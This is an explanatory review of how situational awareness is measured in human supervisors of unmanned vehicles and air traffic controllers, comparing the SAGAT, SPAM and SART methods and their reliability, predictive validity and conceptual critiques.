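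The radio group changed the planner's goals 28.3 times per mission on average, more than twice the checkbox group's 12.4. If awareness came from working with the goals, the radio group should have been the most aware, but it came second in three of the four comparisons and last in the other. Many of its changes may have been wasted effort, because people who can choose only one goal have to keep switching to get an acceptable plan. Four of the ten members complained in writing about this restriction. If the extra changes were wasted, the checkbox group benefited from being able to express its goals easily, and the amount of engagement mattered less.

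Chance could also explain the difference. Each person used only one version of the planner, so a few people who habitually ignored chat messages could have lowered the fixed group's average on both measures.

### How to rerun it

The button needs repair first. Clare recommended letting supervisors mark a hostile target as "ineligible for destruction", which would cancel the attack without changing the label. The log should record the time and cause of every label change, so that a correct change still counts even if it is later reversed.

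Each set of targets and messages should appear equally often with fixed and with changing instructions, so that the researchers can separate the effect of the instructions from the difficulty of the targets. A pilot test would show whether one message is too hard for almost everyone, as seems to have happened in the standard mission. All the unknown targets should be on the map from the start, and there should be more of them, perhaps eight that participants can identify from the intelligence and four that they cannot.

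The questions need to be separate from the intelligence messages. The messages could stay in the chat window, where reading them is part of the operator's job, and the questions could come at the end of the mission with the map hidden. Asking ten questions then would not interrupt operators' control of the vehicles or remind them to read the chat, although it would test memory more than the original questions did. An eye tracker could record how long each group spent looking at the chat window.

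The new experiment would also need more people. The fixed and checkbox groups got 75 and 95 percent of their answers right, but small experiments that find a significant difference tend to overestimate it. If the true figures are 80 and 90 percent, the experiment would need about 35 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This assumes ten questions in each of two missions, a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers, and a significance threshold of 0.025 to allow for the two awareness measures. The researchers should name those two measures as the main outcomes beforehand and analyse them with a mixed logistic model.

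A follow-up experiment could test the paper's explanation by replacing the radio group with a group that sees the checkboxes but doesn't control them. Each member would see the goals change as they had for someone in the checkbox group on the same mission, and would have to confirm each change. Both groups would then have the same planner settings and the same reminders of the goals. If the checkbox group still had higher awareness scores, the benefit would come from choosing the goals. If the two groups scored alike and both beat the fixed group, showing supervisors what the planner is trying to do would be enough.

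## Whether the scores reflect awareness and predict performance

In the MIT experiment, the checkbox group scored highest on both awareness measures but did not perform significantly better over the whole mission. Perhaps the scores did not reflect what people knew, or knowing more did not help much, or the experiment was too small to show that it helped. More than two hundred studies of probe questions provide evidence about the first two possibilities. Reclassification tasks have no comparable body of research, and the closest evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers planted errors in the task and counted how many people noticed.

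### Three tests of a measure

Suppose a researcher has eight probe questions for the sea search and wants to know what the scores are worth. There are three things to test:

- **Sensitivity:** if half the supervisors use a map without battery readings, that half should score lower.
- **Stability:** if the same supervisors run two equally difficult missions, those who score well in the first should tend to score well in the second.
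- **Prediction:** supervisors who score well should find more rafts than others with the same workload and experience.

A measure can be good at comparing two maps but poor at ranking supervisors who use the same map. If almost everyone can answer the battery questions with one map and almost nobody can with the other, the questions will show a large difference between the maps, but supervisors who share a map will all get similar scores.

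Whether the scores predict performance is the hardest to test, because workload and skill can affect both and so make them correlate. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. An overloaded supervisor may therefore answer badly and find few rafts, even if knowing the answers would not have helped them find more. Similarly, an experienced supervisor may do well on both.

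### Endsley's count of successes

Mica Endsley, who devised SAGAT, wrote the largest review of probe questions. The review covers 243 studies and appeared online in 2019 and in print in 2021. To judge sensitivity, Endsley counted the studies in which a measure detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, for example between two levels of automation. SAGAT detected the predicted difference in 94 percent of studies, a group of other real-time probes in 73 percent, and SPAM in 64 percent.

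SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well. SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in six of the 15 studies that checked, while SAGAT did neither in the 11 studies that checked. With only 11 studies, the true rate for SAGAT could still be about one in four. The review also found no link between SAGAT scores and working memory, which weakens the objection that freeze probes are memory tests.

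The 94 percent figure covers only the 64 studies that paused the task, analysed the answers by level or by question, and tested enough people. Endsley selected them from 152 studies that tested SAGAT's sensitivity, and SAGAT proved sensitive in 85.5 percent of the full set. These figures imply that it was sensitive in about 60 of the 64 selected studies and about 70 (80 percent) of the other 88.

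The selection makes sense for finding out how well SAGAT works when researchers follow the instructions, but it may have favoured studies with more chances of success. If a study tests ten independent questions separately and there is no real difference, the chance that at least one result is significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The chance is only 5 percent for a study that combines all the answers into one score. If one significant question was enough to count as a success, excluding the studies with combined scores would have raised the success rate.

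Publication bias could raise the published success rate further. Suppose 100 teams compare displays that really do differ, using a measure that detects the difference half the time. If all 50 teams with a significant result publish, but only ten of the others do, a reviewer would find 50 successes in 60 studies, or 83 percent.

Some publication bias seems likely, because 94 percent is very high for experiments of the usual size. With two groups of 15 people, a study has a 94 percent chance of a significant result only if the groups differ by about 1.3 standard deviations, a very large effect. Studies that test the same people in both conditions can have the same chance with a smaller effect. Publication bias would probably inflate SPAM's figure as well, so SAGAT may still be the more sensitive method.

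The study also counts every finding of no difference as a failure of the measure. If a new map doesn't improve awareness, a good measure should show no difference, but that correct result would lower its sensitivity rate.

Endsley invented SAGAT, so the review's judgments, such as which studies had used SAGAT properly, would be more convincing if someone with no stake in the result had made them. This does not invalidate the review, which draws on studies by many independent teams.

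### Little evidence on stability

In the more recent *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), Moens, Lydon and Cucurachi reviewed 14 systematic reviews covering more than 477 studies and 38 measurement tools of all kinds. Most of the tools had little evidence behind them. SAGAT had the most, and the researchers recommend it as current best practice, although they note that the evidence for its validity comes from Endsley's own reviews. Only four of the 14 reviews explicitly assessed the quality of the studies they included.

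Evidence on stability was especially scarce. In one of the 14 reviews, only two of five SAGAT studies provided any, and it was of low quality. Another review reported a study of nursing students in which Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely people's answers to different questions are related, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers often want at least 0.7. The reviews contained no stability figures for live probes.

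A set of questions can cover the mission well and still have a low alpha, because someone who knows drone 3's battery level may not know what contact 9 is. But the total score is then a poor measure of an individual's awareness, as with the statements about the factory fire.

The air traffic control experiment by Durso and colleagues shows how unstable a short test can be. Each controller answered three SAGAT questions about the present and three about the future, and the two scores correlated at only 0.35. If both sets measured the same thing, the standard formula puts the reliability of all six questions together at

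2 × 0.35 / (1 + 0.35) = 0.52.

Reaching 0.8 would take about 22 questions. These figures are rough because they come from only 12 controllers. The researchers also thought that knowledge of the present and knowledge of the future might be separate.

Unstable scores also weaken any correlation with performance:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the awareness score × reliability of the performance measure).

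If the true correlation between awareness and performance is 0.5, but the awareness score has a reliability of 0.52 and the performance measure a reliability of 0.7, researchers can expect to observe a correlation of only 0.30. A weak observed correlation may therefore come from a test that is too short to be reliable or from a weak relationship between awareness and performance.

### Four measures on the same controllers

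Durso and colleagues compared measures directly in an experiment with 12 instructors who had worked in air traffic control for an average of almost 19 years. Each instructor handled five 30-minute scenarios. Two contained planted errors, and in each of the other three the researchers used one of SART, SAGAT and SPAM, in varying order.

The researchers measured performance in two ways. An expert watched the controllers and marked 27 kinds of behaviour as satisfactory or not. The expert also counted the control actions still needed at the end to get every aircraft out of the sector, where a lower count meant more efficient work. The two measures were almost unrelated in three scenarios, and in the fourth their correlation was −0.47.

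The researchers then tested whether each awareness measure could predict performance in its own scenario beyond what the controllers' workload ratings could. The percentages below show how much of the variation the awareness and workload scores explained together, adjusted for the small sample:

| Awareness measure | Expert's assessment | Awareness scores that helped | Remaining actions | Awareness scores that helped |
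|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, working alone | 69% | Errors detected | 29% | None |
| SART | 35% | Supply of attention | 27% | Demand; understanding (wrong direction) |
| SAGAT | 14% | Answers about the future | 74% | Answers about the future; answers about the present (wrong direction) |
| SPAM | 53% | Answers about the present | 13% | Speed of answers about the future |

"Wrong direction" means that controllers with higher scores left more work undone. Those who did well on SAGAT questions about the present but badly on those about the future had an average of 24 actions remaining, compared with eight for those with the opposite pattern. Durso and colleagues suggest that concentrating on the present may leave less attention for what comes next. In the sea search, a supervisor who keeps checking every battery might likewise fail to plan who will search the east.

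That is possible, but the first group had four people and the second had two. The statistical method also makes chance findings likely, because it selected any workload or awareness score with a p-value below 0.15. With five unrelated scores, at least one would pass that threshold by chance 56 percent of the time. Chance may also explain why controllers who reported high mental demand got worse assessments in the SART scenario but better ones in the SPAM scenario.

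### Errors planted in the scenario

The planted errors resemble the reports in a reclassification task, because both are staged events that an aware person should act on. In one scenario the controller worked alone, and some pilots repeated an instruction wrongly, reported the wrong altitude, disobeyed, or failed to acknowledge a message. In the other, the controller had a partner who was secretly working with the researchers and made mistakes such as entering the wrong route for an aircraft. The researchers scored four errors in each scenario.

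The controllers noticed about half of the errors, 50 percent when alone and 54 percent with the partner. Those who did well in one scenario did not tend to do well in the other (r = −0.18). This shows that four events provide little information about one person, and the sea search has the same limitation because it has only four labels to change. It doesn't show that noticing errors is purely luck, because with 12 people the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.4.

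Error detection, together with how rushed the controllers felt, best predicted the expert's assessment, but detection did not predict the remaining actions. The expert had helped to devise the errors and noted controllers' mistakes while watching, so missing an error could have lowered the assessment directly. A mission that rewards relabelling would raise the same problem. If the number of rafts saved depends on the labels, relabelling will predict that number partly because it is part of what the number measures.

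Durso and colleagues also tested whether the other measures could predict who noticed the errors. None could when the controller worked alone. In the team scenario, correct SAGAT answers about the present explained 20 percent of the variation (p < 0.08), and how long controllers took to answer SPAM's telephone explained 33 percent. SART explained none. On this evidence, probe scores are a poor substitute for a staged event, even though both are meant to measure awareness.

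### Two later comparisons

A 2008 experiment used 21 beginners and a simpler air traffic simulation. After four days of introduction and training, they ran a 20-minute test on each of five days. They answered six SPAM questions during one run, 15 SAGAT-style questions at the end of another, and a SART questionnaire after a third. The researchers allowed for workload ratings first, then tested how much more of the variation in performance each measure could explain:

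| Performance measure | SART | SAGAT-style questions | SPAM answer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft leaving incorrectly | 20% | 19% (p = 0.08) | No link |
| Aircraft too close together or to a boundary | 24% (supply of attention only) | 12% (p = 0.10) | 37% |
| Collisions | No link | No link | 19% |
| Aircraft leaving correctly | No link | No link | 26% |
| Delays | No link | No link | No link |

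SPAM answer times predicted the most outcomes, but aircraft waited about 40 percent longer to enter the sector in the SPAM runs than in the others. People who were struggling may have answered slowly and also been disrupted most by the questions. Among people who reported a high workload, answer times did not predict how often aircraft came too close to each other. The researchers suspected that these people had neglected the questions to keep up with the traffic.

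The experiment was not a fair test of SAGAT, because all its questions came at the end, and people got only 35 percent of them right. The three measures' percentages did not differ significantly for aircraft that came too close.

Shayne Loft and colleagues (2015) used a task more like the sea search. Participants watched a tactical map and a sonar display to track how contacts behaved relative to their own submarine and to landmarks. They answered either SPAM or SAGAT questions during each scenario and also rated their workload and awareness. Both kinds of probe predicted performance beyond what the ratings could, but only SAGAT did so on all three of the participants' tasks. SAGAT slightly raised reported workload without harming performance, and SPAM caused no disruption.

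In this experiment, questions about the past predicted performance better than questions about the present or future. Among the air traffic controllers, questions about the future had best predicted how much work remained. The results probably differ because a submarine operator judges contacts by how they have behaved over time, whereas a controller has to clear aircraft out of the sector before they cause trouble. A sea-search supervisor has to do both, for example by connecting a new contact with a report from eight minutes earlier and foreseeing which drone will next need recharging. The right questions therefore depend on what performance the researcher wants to predict.

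### The average link with performance

Two meta-analyses have combined the results of many such studies. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) collected 678 correlations between performance and ten measures of awareness, drawn from 77 papers. The average correlation was 0.26. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, and the researchers could not explain most of that spread. They concluded that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

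A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in performance. About 58 percent of supervisors in the better-scoring half would perform above the median, compared with 50 percent if the scores were unrelated to performance. The correlation is too weak to use for choosing which individuals should supervise drones. If the link is causal, it may be strong enough to matter when comparing displays that thousands of people will use.

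*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan, Zhao and Jia, 2026) combined 265 results from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and found a moderate positive link between awareness and task performance. This is closer to the conclusion that the link is weak than the labels suggest, because researchers commonly call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate.

Endsley's review was more favourable, but Bakdash's team published a critique of it in 2020. Endsley had given a paper the top score for prediction if at least one of its correlations was significant, however many were not, and had averaged only the significant ones. The average is much lower when the rest are included. The finding that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance equally well may still be right, because Endsley selected correlations the same way for both, but the review does not reliably show how well either predicts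 it.

Unreliable scores would weaken even a strong link between awareness and performance, so the low average correlation doesn't prove that knowledge is unimportant. If both the awareness scores and the performance measures had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.26 would correspond to a true one of 0.52. But a correlation can also overstate how much awareness improves performance, because skilled people tend to score well on everything. Durso and colleagues warned that their results could reflect differences between people, between scenarios, or both. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing each supervisor in many missions and checking whether they perform better in the missions where they answer more questions correctly.

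### Self-ratings against probe scores

People's ratings of their own awareness often disagree with their probe scores. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis found that most studies showed no significant correlation between SART ratings and probe scores, though a few showed moderate ones. Two other rating scales gave inconsistent results. A scale designed for uneventful jobs agreed with SAGAT, but in only one study, of simulated train driving.

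Endsley argues that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than knowledge. One study of QUASA, a method that asks people to judge statements and rate their confidence, supports this. People who rated their own awareness higher on SART were more confident in their judgments but less accurate. Ratings collected after a mission can also depend on how it went. A supervisor who found every raft by luck may conclude that they knew what was going on.

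*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of measure on 31 people, who each used a tablet to help 20 simulated robots find a target. They marked dangerous areas that the robots could not detect and swiped to push the robots in a direction. Each task lasted five minutes, with two pauses for SAGAT questions (28 in total), and ended with a SART questionnaire. Everyone completed three versions of the task, then repeated them.

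In the second round, people with higher SAGAT scores got their robots closer to the target (r = −0.61 between score and distance). SART ratings did not correlate significantly with distance. With 31 people, the true correlation for SAGAT could be from about −0.3 to −0.8. The researchers also focused on the second round partly because it had more significant correlations, so the true correlation is probably weaker than −0.61.

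Good performance may also raise the scores by making the questions easier. Many questions asked where the robots and the target were, and it is easier to say where most of the robots are when they have all gathered in one place. In the sea search, a supervisor who has already settled most of the contacts has fewer left to remember. Researchers should check whether answers early in a mission predict later performance.

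Wattearachchi and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.51 between SAGAT and SART. They conclude that people who knew more also felt more aware, but a negative correlation means that people who knew more tended to feel less aware. Either the minus sign or the conclusion is a mistake, so the study doesn't show whether the two measures agree.

Self-ratings are still useful beside probe scores, because the comparison can show which supervisors have lost track without knowing it.

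### The dispute over the concept

Some critics doubt that situational awareness can explain anything. John Flach warned in 1995 that such explanations are easily circular. For example, an investigator may say that a pilot made an error because the pilot had lost situational awareness, when the only evidence of that loss is the error itself. Charles Billings, in the volume edited by Garland and Endsley, repeated the warning and added that "you cannot measure or quantify an abstraction". Both still thought the term could be useful for marking out a set of problems to study.

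In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called situational awareness a "folk model", an everyday idea expressed in technical terms. They argued that a folk model replaces one broad label with another instead of breaking a phenomenon into smaller parts that researchers can study, as a scientific explanation does. They also argued that a folk model fits so many situations that no evidence can prove it wrong.

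Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concept of situational awareness, that researchers can measure it separately from performance, and that doing so helps to choose a remedy. For example, a drone supervisor who doesn't know that no drones are searching the east may need a better map, while one who knows but has no time to act needs fewer drones. Both leave the east unsearched, so performance alone would not show which change to make.

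This answers the charge of circularity if researchers measure awareness before the error and independently of it. If the supervisor says at minute 22 that all four areas have a drone, and by minute 30 has still not sent one east, the wrong answer is evidence of poor awareness that later performance could have contradicted. The charge still applies when an investigator infers the loss of awareness from the accident itself.

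The charge that nothing could prove the concept wrong is harder to answer. Because Endsley's theory separates awareness from performance, supporters can explain away almost any correlation between the two, including any in the range that Bakdash and colleagues found. They could make the theory easier to test by predicting which gaps in knowledge will cause which errors. For example, they might predict that supervisors who don't know the east is empty will send a drone there later than those who do, but will be no slower to relabel contacts.

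### What the measures record if the critics are right

Designers can use probe answers without deciding whether supervisors had "good situational awareness". If 18 of 20 supervisors know at minute 22 that drone 3 is going home to recharge, but only six know that nothing is searching the east, the designers can use that result to make uncovered areas easier to see on the map.

The critics' objections apply more to the total score. Adding up answers about batteries, contacts and search areas assumes that they all reflect one underlying quality, which the evidence on stability does little to support. Without such a quality, the total depends on which questions were asked, and a different set could reverse the ranking of two supervisors. Grouping the questions by the decision they serve would avoid this.

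A reclassification task records whether people turned reports into correct labels in time. This matters in itself if the labels determine where lifeboats go. But researchers fall into the circular reasoning Flach described if they treat a missed label as proof of lost awareness and then use the lost awareness to explain the miss. Asking people about the contact after the deadline can avoid this by providing evidence of awareness that is separate from the label.

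Using both measures on the same contacts would also let researchers test directly whether knowing what a contact is makes supervisors more likely to correct its label. Shortly after the report about contact 5, they could use a freeze probe to ask half the supervisors what the contact is, and leave the other half undisturbed. If those who answered "raft" were no more likely to correct the label than those who answered "debris", knowing what the contact is would seem to have little to do with relabelling it. Comparing the two halves would show whether the question itself had prompted people to relabel the contact.
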